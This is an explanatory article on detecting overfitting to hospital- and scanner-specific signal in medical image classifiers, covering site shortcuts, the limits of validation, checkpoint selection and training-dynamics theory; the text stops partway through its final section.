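# Detecting overfitting to hospital-specific signal in medical image models during training

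## What is hospital-specific signal, and how can a model overfit to it?

A medical image classifier takes in an X-ray, scan or digitised tissue slide and returns the probability of a disease. Developers often train one on images pooled from several hospitals, and those images differ in ways unrelated to illness. Site signal, also called institution-specific signal, is anything in an image that reveals which hospital, scanner or protocol produced it. If one hospital has far more disease than another, a classifier can score well on their images by telling the hospitals apart, but this fails on images from a new hospital.

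### Training an image classifier

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer uses adjustable settings, called weights, to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list. This list is the image's representation, or embedding, at that layer. The last layer turns the final representation into a probability.

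Training starts from images with known labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The training program runs a small batch of images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a training run may last for dozens of epochs. The network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that reduces the error, even one outside the lungs that a doctor wouldn't count as evidence.

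Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone with these checkpoints can run the same image through the network from, for example, epoch 2 and epoch 20 and compare the two representations.

Developers hold some patients back from training to estimate how the network will do on new patients. During training, they use the score on one group of these patients, the validation set, to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. They compute the final score on a separate group, the test set. Often both groups come from the same hospitals as the training images, and this is called internal validation. Held-out-hospital validation uses a hospital that supplied no training data. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

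### Sources of site signal

The most obvious hospital-specific signal on chest X-rays is lettering. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and hospitals use different styles of token. Scanner software may also stamp a facility code in the corner of every image. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives this code as an example of text a classifier could use instead of the lungs.

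Other differences come from the machines and from how hospitals store files. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta equipment and the emergency department used Fujifilm, and the archive held the Fujifilm images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Compression also leaves traces, as does the way staff position patients. The shoulders sit higher in the frame in some collections than in others, and an X-ray beam that enters from the front makes the heart look larger than one that enters from behind.

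In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), operators choose an echo time, a repetition time and a flip angle, and each affects the contrast between tissues. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much performance drops when the scanner manufacturer changes. They split each of seven public datasets by manufacturer, trained a network on one side and tested it on both, and repeated everything ten times. Average AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT, where acquisition is more standardised. Most of the MRI drop comes from one result, a prostate model trained on Siemens scans whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is close to guessing. Without that result, the average MRI drop would be about 0.03. These drops don't show that the networks had used the scanner as a clue, because a tumour may simply look different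 on the other machine.

To make a digital tissue slide, a laboratory fixes the tissue, slices it, stains the slices with dyes and scans them. Every step varies from place to place, and some of the resulting differences are invisible in normal viewing. In *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2025) removed the colour from a slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumour data, and stretched its contrast. This revealed stripes from the scanner and air bubbles. Marks like these, which come from how the image was made and not from the patient's disease, are called acquisition artefacts. Earlier work that Sildnes and colleagues review found that common methods for evening out stain colours did not stop models from learning such artefacts.

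### When the hospital predicts the disease

Site signal can harm a diagnosis only if it carries information about the label, which it does when hospitals differ in how common the disease is or in what they count as disease. The hospitals in Zech and colleagues' data differed in both ways. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of radiographs had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling was also looser at Mount Sinai, where the software that turned written reports into labels marked a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned the disease only as a possibility.

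The same finding can imply very different probabilities of disease at different hospitals. Suppose a hazy patch is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia after seeing the patch are three times the odds before. At Mount Sinai, where the starting odds are 0.342 to 0.658, the patch raises the probability of pneumonia to about 61%. At the NIH, it raises the probability to only about 3.5%. Both probabilities are correct for their hospitals, so a network that adjusts its output to the hospital makes fewer errors on the pooled data, and training will push it to do so. The adjustment has no basis at a third hospital. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere is called a shortcut.

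The problem persists even when all the data comes from a single hospital. Among patients who had portable scans at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly.

### Memorising, encoding and relying

Overfitting in the classical sense is memorisation. A network with millions of weights can store the quirks of individual training images and match each image to its label. Its score on the training set keeps rising while its score on new patients from the same hospitals stalls and then falls. Developers use a validation set to detect this, and limit it by stopping training when the validation score stops improving.

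Encoding is the presence of site information in a representation, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers usually look for it with a site probe, a small classifier trained on frozen representations to predict the hospital or scanner. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) probed 18 public foundation models, which are large pretrained networks whose representations others can reuse. On chest X-rays from a multi-site American collection, the probes identified the scanner maker out of 15 with an accuracy of 0.857 and the institution out of 37 with an accuracy of 0.466, compared with 0.319 and 0.203 for always guessing the most common answer. The models encoded this information even though identifying scanners was not part of their purpose. It need not affect a diagnosis, because a disease classifier built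 on the same representations can assign it zero weight.

Reliance is the degree to which the disease prediction changes when the site signal changes. A classifier that raises its estimate of pneumonia whenever a Mount Sinai token appears is relying on site signal. This rule works on average for images from the training hospitals, including images of patients who were not in the training set, but it fails at new hospitals. Testing on more patients from the training hospitals therefore won't reveal the problem. Zech and colleagues likewise distinguish failure at new hospitals from overfitting in the statistical sense. They had stopped training early, in the standard way, and their network did generalise to new patients from the hospitals it had trained on.

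Encoding a hospital cue is necessary for a model to rely on it, but not sufficient. A high probe score is therefore a reason to investigate, but showing whether the model relies on the cue takes a further test, such as altering the site signal and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The standard demonstration is still the 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who assembled 158,323 chest radiographs: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They used DenseNet-121, a network of about seven million weights pretrained on ordinary photographs. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets. In the pneumonia experiments, they used the Indiana radiographs only as test data from an outside hospital.

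The model trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. Neither model did significantly worse on Indiana patients than on patients from its own hospital. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from the two, and 0.815 on Indiana patients. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone, ignoring the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

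The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, above the single-hospital models' 0.725 and 0.756, so these results don't show that pooling made the model worse. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, though, and the margins of error overlap. Still, the score of 0.931 would have led a hospital in Indiana to expect a much better model.

A separate network, trained to identify which hospital system an image came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. The left and right markers helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have hidden the source.

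A model that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built five artificial training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
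| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores agreed. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score, if anything, fell. The network, the hospitals and the amount of data stayed the same, so the pattern is hard to explain unless the network relied on which hospital an image came from. The Indiana scores are rough because of the 39 cases, but the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts.

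### COVID-19 radiographs

A more extreme case arose early in 2020, when several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so a network could classify every training image correctly by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive radiographs, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negatives from the NIH. Their models scored highly on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems.

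DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Training on a second dataset, in which the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain, didn't fix the problem either.

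They used an ordinary training routine of 30 epochs and kept the epoch with the best validation AUC. Because the validation images came from the same sources as the training images, selecting the epoch this way could not penalize reliance on shortcuts. Even the external test may have understated that reliance, because some cues, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, can carry over from one hospital to another.

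Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* after cropping the images to the lung area to remove lettering in the corners. Their worst model had an AUC of 1.00 on the sources it had trained on and 0.38 on others. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the cues the model learned in training tended to predict the wrong label on the other sources.

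### Large pathology models since 2025

These studies used small networks by today's standards, but larger models pretrained on millions of varied slides still encode which hospital a slide came from. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 pathology foundation models on tissue images from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. One reason they give is that self-supervised pretraining, which uses no diagnostic labels, captures whatever differences the data contain, including technical ones. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, classifiers could identify the hospital of origin from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy.

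There is also evidence that classifiers rely on this encoded hospital signal. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined cancer-type classifiers built on ten such models and found that the classifiers' mistakes came from confusion with images of other cancer types from the same medical centre. BIFOLD describes a case from the 2026 study in which a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy samples.

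## Why can a good validation score hide the problem?

A site shortcut passes internal validation because the validation images carry the same site signal as the training images, with the same link to disease. Early stopping won't catch it either, since learning the shortcut improves the validation score.

### A model that reads only the hospital

Suppose Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and 40% of the patients at A have the disease, compared with 5% at B. A model uses none of the anatomy and gives every image from A a score of 0.40 and every image from B a score of 0.05.

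There are 450 diseased and 1,550 healthy images, which form 697,500 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. For the AUC, the model earns one point for each pair in which it scores the diseased image higher, and half a point for each tie.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Pairs | Points per pair | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 400 × 950 = 380,000 | 1 | 380,000 |
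| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | ½ | 120,000 |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | ½ | 23,750 |
| B | A | 50 × 600 = 30,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 523,750 points, and dividing by 697,500 gives a pooled AUC of 0.751. Inside either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC there is exactly 0.5, which means the model doesn't separate sick patients from healthy ones. Its pooled score is still about the same as the 0.750 that Zech and colleagues' NIH-trained network achieved on new NIH patients.

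Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give the formula for any number of sources. Write P_k and N_k for the numbers of diseased and healthy cases at source k, and P and N for the totals. The AUC available from the source alone is then:

(sum of P_j × N_k where source j has the higher disease rate + half the sum of P_j × N_k where the rates are equal) ÷ (P × N)

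The equal-rate sum includes each source paired with itself. A developer needs only the label counts to compute it, so they can do this before training.

Polak and colleagues work with voice recordings, but the arithmetic is the same for images. To test whether real classifiers could raise their scores by recognizing the source dataset, they shuffled the depression labels within each of five datasets. This kept each dataset's depression rate but removed any link between voice and illness. They then compared pooled cross-validation with testing on a dataset left out of training. The pooled score was higher by 0.003 with three datasets (for which the formula gives a source-only AUC of 0.567), by 0.023 with four (0.621) and by 0.060 with all five (0.697). Three overlapping combinations are too few to fit a curve, but the gap grew with the source-only AUC, as the formula predicts.

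They also went back to the true labels and removed speakers so that every dataset had the same depression rate. For one speech model, this reduced the gap between the pooled and left-out scores from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing the rates left the gap at 0.209, so the smaller sample does not explain the reduction.

### Plotting pooled and within-hospital AUC

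A first diagnostic, based on the two-hospital example, is to compute the AUC within each hospital at every checkpoint and plot the average beside the pooled AUC. This does not require access to the model's representations.

If the model is getting better at recognising disease, the lines for within-hospital and pooled AUC should both rise. Suppose instead that the within-hospital AUC stays at 0.70 at both hospitals while the pooled AUC climbs from 0.70 to 0.83. All of the gain then comes from pairs with one image from each hospital, and 0.83 is what the model would score if it ranked every image from A above every image from B. It is useful to add a horizontal line at 0.751, the AUC from ranking images by hospital alone. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting this number from a model's score, and a model can score above it.

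Some researchers no longer report AUC over pooled patients. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) computes it for each patient cohort and combines the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows performance to differ between cohorts. The paper's stated reason is that a model could raise its pooled AUC by telling cohorts apart.

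A gap between the lines can also come from differences between the hospitals' patients. If hospital A treats very ill inpatients, even those without pneumonia may have other lung problems that resemble it. The model would then give A's images higher scores overall, even if it used no scanner marks.

Pooled AUC can also be lower than the average AUC across centres. *Cyst-X* (Pan, Durak and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers of pancreatic cyst risk on MRI scans from seven centres, using centres left out of training as test sets. It compared ordinary training with federated training, in which centres share model weights but not images. The average AUC across centres was almost the same for ordinary training (0.712) and federated training (0.710). When patients were pooled, the AUC was 0.775 for ordinary training and 0.624 for federated training. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that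 scores from different centres may not be comparable, because the same score can correspond to a different risk at each centre.

The within-hospital line can also miss a model's reliance on the hospital, because adding a fixed amount to every score from A leaves the ranking inside A, and so its AUC, unchanged. It also misses shortcuts inside a hospital, such as the separate X-ray machines for wards and emergency patients at Mount Sinai, unless the developer splits the images by machine as well. The line is also noisy when there are few diseased patients. If the validation set is a tenth of the images in the example, it includes only five diseased patients from B, and a model that is guessing could easily score anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76 there. The value at one checkpoint then means little, but a steady divergence over many epochs is worth investigating.

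### Choosing what to hold out

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to test designs, advises first deciding what will be new when the model is used, then splitting the data on that basis. Many medical imaging studies split by patient, keeping all of one person's images on the same side. This exposes a model that has memorised individuals, without discarding any images. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites retinal-scan experiments in which improper splitting raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that runs from −1 to 1, by up to 0.43. But a patient-level split leaves the same link between hospital and disease in both the training and validation data.

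Cross-validation, which repeats the split with different patients, gives a steadier estimate of performance. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found that on small medical datasets it predicted later test performance better than a single split. However, it still estimates performance at the training hospitals.

The precision of a validation score matters when a developer compares an internal score with an external one. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on its original test patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. When they resampled the training data 200 times and retrained, the new models' AUCs on the original test patients ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. A lucky split may therefore explain much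 of a drop that looks like a failure to generalise.

Holding out a whole hospital prevents the model from relying on hospital-specific signal to score well, because what it learned about A and B is not a reliable guide to the disease rate at C. But when there are few hospitals, holding one out can leave few diseased images for training or testing. In the example, holding out A removes 400 of the 450 diseased images from training, and holding out B leaves only 50 for testing.

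A model's score at a held-out hospital also depends on which hospital is held out. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on images from one Fujifilm model at one Spanish hospital. At a second hospital, AUC fell by 0.098 on images from the same Fujifilm model and by 0.189 on images from a Carestream machine. On images from a General Electric machine, which converts X-ray exposure into pixel values differently, the classifier was no better than chance. All its training images came from one hospital and one type of machine, so it could not have learned to use either to predict the label. Testing at a held-out hospital can show that a model fails, but the failure may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

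Holding out each hospital in turn gives a score for every site and lets every image serve in both training and testing. It requires one training run per hospital, and none of those runs produces the final model trained on data from all the hospitals. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) used this design on stomach-tissue slides from five hospitals. One hospital was the hardest for almost every method despite having many slides, and four variants of the same model all misclassified the same 21.1% of them. A developer who had held out only one of the other four hospitals would not have discovered this problem. The average score is still very uncertain with only a handful of centres, as *Model validation in machine learning* points out.

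Another approach is to build a validation set from the training hospitals, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy images from each. The hospital then carries no information about the label, and the hospital-only model's pooled AUC drops to 0.5. With a cut-off between its two scores, this model would classify every patient at A as diseased and every patient at B as healthy, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst) would be zero. The size of the set is limited by the rarest group. B has 50 diseased images, which allows a balanced set of 200 images out of 2,000, or 20 if only a tenth of the data is for validation. The set also can't be used to measure performance on an unfamiliar scanner, because every image comes from a training hospital.

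A useful check is to score the same model on a set where the source does predict the label, since a model that relies on the source should do much better there. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on breast-screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador, then added abnormal cases from two outside datasets that contain no normal screening exams. AUC on the Newfoundland test patients fell from 0.737 to 0.620. A separate classifier built on the same frozen network could tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly, and the researchers concluded that the added images had pushed the model towards detecting the source.

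Their other test doesn't fit this explanation well. They added outside abnormal cases to the test set too, so a model that recognised the source would have identified those cases as abnormal, yet AUC was still only 0.648. The outside cases may have hurt performance for another reason, such as their abnormalities being more obvious than those found in screening.

### Why a held-out hospital wears out

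If a developer scores every checkpoint on a held-out hospital and keeps the best, the winning score is too high. Suppose 30 checkpoints all have a true AUC of 0.75 at that hospital, and sampling error moves each measurement by about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 would average about 0.81. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real winning score is inflated by less than this.

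Choosing the epoch by its score at one hospital also introduces a bias that more patients from that hospital would not remove. The model at that epoch relies on a mix of cues that suits that hospital's scanners and patients but may not suit the next hospital's. If the developer changes the learning rate or the image processing after seeing the score, that hospital's data also influences the weights.

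*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how far sampling error can move measured accuracy from true accuracy. The bound grows with the square root of log(2T/α), where T is the number of checkpoints and α is the accepted chance of error. At α = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 times as wide for 50 checkpoints as for one. The bound does not apply if validation results have fed back into training.

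The remedy is to choose checkpoints on one hospital's data and report the final score on data from another hospital not used in any decision. If the hospitals rotate through the test role, this requires a second rotation inside the first. With five hospitals, each serves in turn as the final test while the other four take turns as the validation set for choosing the checkpoint, for a total of 20 training runs before any retraining.

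### Early stopping on Camelyon17

An experiment from 2026 shows how far wrong the training hospitals' own validation score can lead. Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, cut into small patches that a model must classify as tumour or normal. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, used hospitals 1 to 3 as the source of labelled data and hospital 5 as the target, where the model would have to work. They left hospital 4 out. Their method chooses a checkpoint without any labels from the target:

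1. Fine-tune a large pretrained image network on about 302,000 labelled source patches, and score it after every epoch.
2. Train a second copy of the network on about 34,000 source patches reserved for validation, then freeze it.
3. Run the second network on half of the patches from hospital 5, and record its tumour probability for each. These probabilities are the pseudo-labels.
4. Compare every checkpoint's predictions with the pseudo-labels, and select the checkpoint with the lowest log-loss.
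5. Measure the selected checkpoint on the other half of hospital 5, using the true labels.

Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Weill and Wang compared their choice with the usual one, the checkpoint with the lowest log-loss on the source validation patches. They also used hospital 5's true labels to find the best possible choice. The table gives the epoch chosen in each case and its log-loss at hospital 5.

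| Training run | Source validation | Pseudo-labels | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | epoch 8: 1.94 | epoch 1: 0.66 | epoch 1: 0.66 |
| 2 | epoch 18: 2.28 | epoch 2: 1.08 | epoch 5: 0.32 |
| 3 | epoch 21: 2.05 | epoch 13: 0.71 | epoch 2: 0.31 |
| Mean log-loss | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The source validation curve alone would have made the first run look healthy. Log-loss on the source validation patches fell from 0.111 after epoch 1 to 0.040 after epoch 8, while log-loss at hospital 5 rose from 0.659 to 1.953.

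A model that gave every patch a probability of 50% would have a log-loss of 0.69. The checkpoints chosen by source validation were three times worse than that, and even the pseudo-label choices were slightly worse on average. Scores this bad require confident mistakes. The loss on a patch is 4.6 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, but only 0.92 when it gives it 40%, though accuracy counts either as one error. Accuracy therefore makes the problem look milder in the third run, at 69.5% for source validation, 75.7% for pseudo-labels and 86.1% for the best choice. In the first run, accuracy also shows the problem clearly, at 53.1% against 73.2%.

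There were only three runs, and in the third the pseudo-labels missed the best checkpoint by eleven epochs. The method may also fail to detect shortcuts, because the second network was trained on data from the same three hospitals. If that network relies on their site signal, its pseudo-labels will give higher scores to checkpoints that do the same. Weill and Wang's mathematical guarantee covers simpler models and assumes that a given image is equally likely to show tumour at every hospital. They say that differences in staining and scanning probably break this assumption here.

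They attribute the late-epoch failures to overfitting to features specific to the source hospitals. The best epochs came early, which is consistent with the network learning such features late in training, but the experiment didn't examine what the network had encoded.

Many training programs keep only the checkpoint with the best validation score and overwrite the rest. On Camelyon17, this would have overwritten the checkpoints worth keeping. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to save every checkpoint. It compared criteria for choosing a checkpoint on ordinary tables and photographs, with no change of hospital or source, using the same criteria both to rank checkpoints after a full-length run and to end training early. No criterion was best throughout. Choosing by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often worked well after a full run but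 could do worse when it also decided when to stop.

### Choosing among checkpoints with similar accuracy

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a rule for choosing a checkpoint that uses more than accuracy on the source validation data. The rule keeps every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best. It scores these on log-loss and on calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. It then rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 and picks the checkpoint whose higher score is lowest.

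On 360 training runs with two collections of non-medical images, the rule lowered average log-loss on an unseen source by 0.030 compared with choosing by accuracy alone, and it also lowered calibration error. Accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Results varied considerably between runs, and 14.1% of the full set of 540, which includes the runs used to develop the rule, lost at least one percentage point of accuracy. The accuracy filter was essential because, without it, choosing by calibration error picked the network from before training in about 95% of runs on one collection, where that network's accuracy was around 2%.

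The rule offers little protection against a site shortcut. On Camelyon17, choosing checkpoints by log-loss on source validation data still selected late epochs. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to source data can always find the best checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree about a single image, a new hospital could consist of images like that one, and the source data can't show which checkpoint would be right there. In a separate comparison, they chose checkpoints by accuracy on a source left out of training. This gave lower log-loss and calibration error on the unseen target than their own rule did with ordinary validation data, but it required extra training runs.

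## Are site cues learned early or late in training?

Site cues that are easy to learn probably start to influence a network's predictions early, often within the first few epochs, but the harm to performance at new hospitals can keep growing until late in training. The late decline on Camelyon17 fits this pattern, but it doesn't show when the network first learned the hospital cues. None of the studies below tracked a hospital cue epoch by epoch in real multi-hospital data. The evidence on timing comes from theory, toy images and medical images with artificial marks.

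### Why easy cues come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit easy cues before hard ones. Training favours whatever reduces the error fastest. A difference in overall brightness affects every pixel, while a small nodule affects only a few, so if both predict the label, using brightness usually reduces the error faster.

Much of the theory uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Under this approximation and with squared-error loss, the network's output splits into patterns that it learns at different speeds. After training time t, the fraction of a pattern still unlearned is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If the hospital pattern's eigenvalue is four times the disease pattern's, the network will still have 47%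 of the disease pattern to learn when it has 5% of the hospital pattern left.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues. Their proof covers linear networks trained on clustered data. Patterns that match larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, and a shortcut shared by most training images creates a large cluster. The shortcut also keeps more influence on the output after training, provided the images within each cluster vary. They found similar behaviour in experiments with networks up to ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier.

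In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Every few epochs, they ran the network on whole pictures of landbirds over land, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. The outputs for the backgrounds stabilized much earlier in training than the outputs for the birds.

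Their theorem gives a condition for this. Let α be the share of training images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature. The shortcut leads at first if:

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

During that initial period, the expected loss is below 0.69 (the loss from guessing 50%) on images where the shortcut agrees with the label, and above 0.69 on images where it conflicts. For this to happen at α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the true feature. In the earlier two-hospital example, with disease rates of 40% and 5%, treating hospital A as "diseased" and B as "healthy" gives the right label for 1,350 of 2,000 images, so α is 0.675. The site signal would then have to be about 2.9 times as strong as the true feature. These thresholds are rough, because the theorem uses the NTK approximation and a simple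 statistical model of the data. The theorem also doesn't give the length of the initial period in epochs.

### How a shortcut holds back the true feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes ordinary training of a small nonlinear network on random batches, without the NTK approximation. Each input is a list of values that are +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts the label alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in most examples.

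Training then goes through these phases:

1. Very early on, the weights that read the shortcut line up with the weights that produce the output.
2. Once aligned, they reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The true feature grows too, but from a much smaller start.
3. The network now classifies most examples correctly and confidently using the shortcut. Those examples have little error left to correct, so the pressure to learn the true feature fades.

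By the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on those that conflict with it. This happens even when the model has enough data that it would have learned the true feature without the shortcut. The full proof requires a nearly perfect shortcut, with the share of conflicting examples shrinking towards zero as the inputs get longer.

When conflicting examples are more common, the true feature can catch up. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, several of the network's units switched to it around step 500. They also derive a crossing time for a simplified network with one unit. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives a related formula for how much the shortcut slows learning of the true feature. If m is the share of conflicting examples, a fully learned shortcut multiplies the training signal for the true feature by 4m(1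 − m). The table applies both formulas. The crossing-time column uses a starting strength of 0.01 for the true feature.

| Conflicting examples | Training signal left for the true feature | Time until the true feature overtakes, relative to the 10% case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 36% | 1 |
| 1% | 4% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 32 |

In many of the early COVID-19 datasets, source and label always matched, so nothing in training would correct the shortcut. In the two-hospital example, site and label conflict in 32.5% of images and, by the formula, 88% of the training signal remains, so the network should learn site and disease at about the same time.

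The shortcut is also more useful in hospital data than in these theoretical models, where the true feature predicts the label perfectly and a network that has learned it gains little from anything else. A hazy patch on an X-ray doesn't determine the diagnosis, so information about the hospital would keep reducing the training error even after the network had learned to interpret the lungs well.

### When the phases overlap

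Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) give a third account in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, which treats training as a contest between images. They trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in Colored-MNIST, using colour as a shortcut that agreed with the answer 90% of the time. The network learned colour quickly, and digit shape became dominant only later. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the raw pixels, compared with 17% for the digit class.

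In the game, every image is a player that pushes the network's weights towards using either colour or shape, and its payoff is the drop in its own error. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads. Li and colleagues prove that colour wins in the long run if each training step uses the whole training set, and shape wins if each step uses a small random batch. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, which may be relevant to grainy scans. The proofs assume that the network has already formed separate parts for colour and shape, and that each image follows one of two strategies.

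Qiu and colleagues show that a network doesn't always learn a shortcut before the true feature. They built artificial tasks in which they could set the difficulty of both. When the shortcut was far easier, the network learned it almost completely before starting on the true feature, but it learned them at the same time when both consisted of a series of steps of increasing difficulty. Even a shortcut nearly as hard as the true feature slowed learning.

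This is a problem for methods that use an early checkpoint's mistakes to identify the conflicting images. On the overlapping tasks, the Jaccard score between those mistakes and the actual conflicting images (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either) was below 0.5. An early checkpoint may therefore have learned more than site cues.

Networks also tend to keep encoding the shortcut after they learn the true feature. Qiu and colleagues could still decode the shortcut long afterward when it correlated strongly with the label, but it faded when the two agreed only about 60% of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same persistence in their simulations. A model may therefore still encode the hospital strongly while relying on it less.

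### Evidence for a late change

In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) looked for the moment when a network comes to rely on a shortcut. They tracked the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input image X and the network's representation Z, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. It is high when the representation preserves many details of the image and low when it discards most of them.

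Their reasoning comes from information-bottleneck theory, which holds that a network first takes in information about its inputs and then compresses it, keeping what it needs to predict the label. A shortcut allows extreme compression. If a white patch appears on every even digit, the network can sort odd from even using a single bit that records whether the patch is there, while telling the digits apart by shape takes more information.

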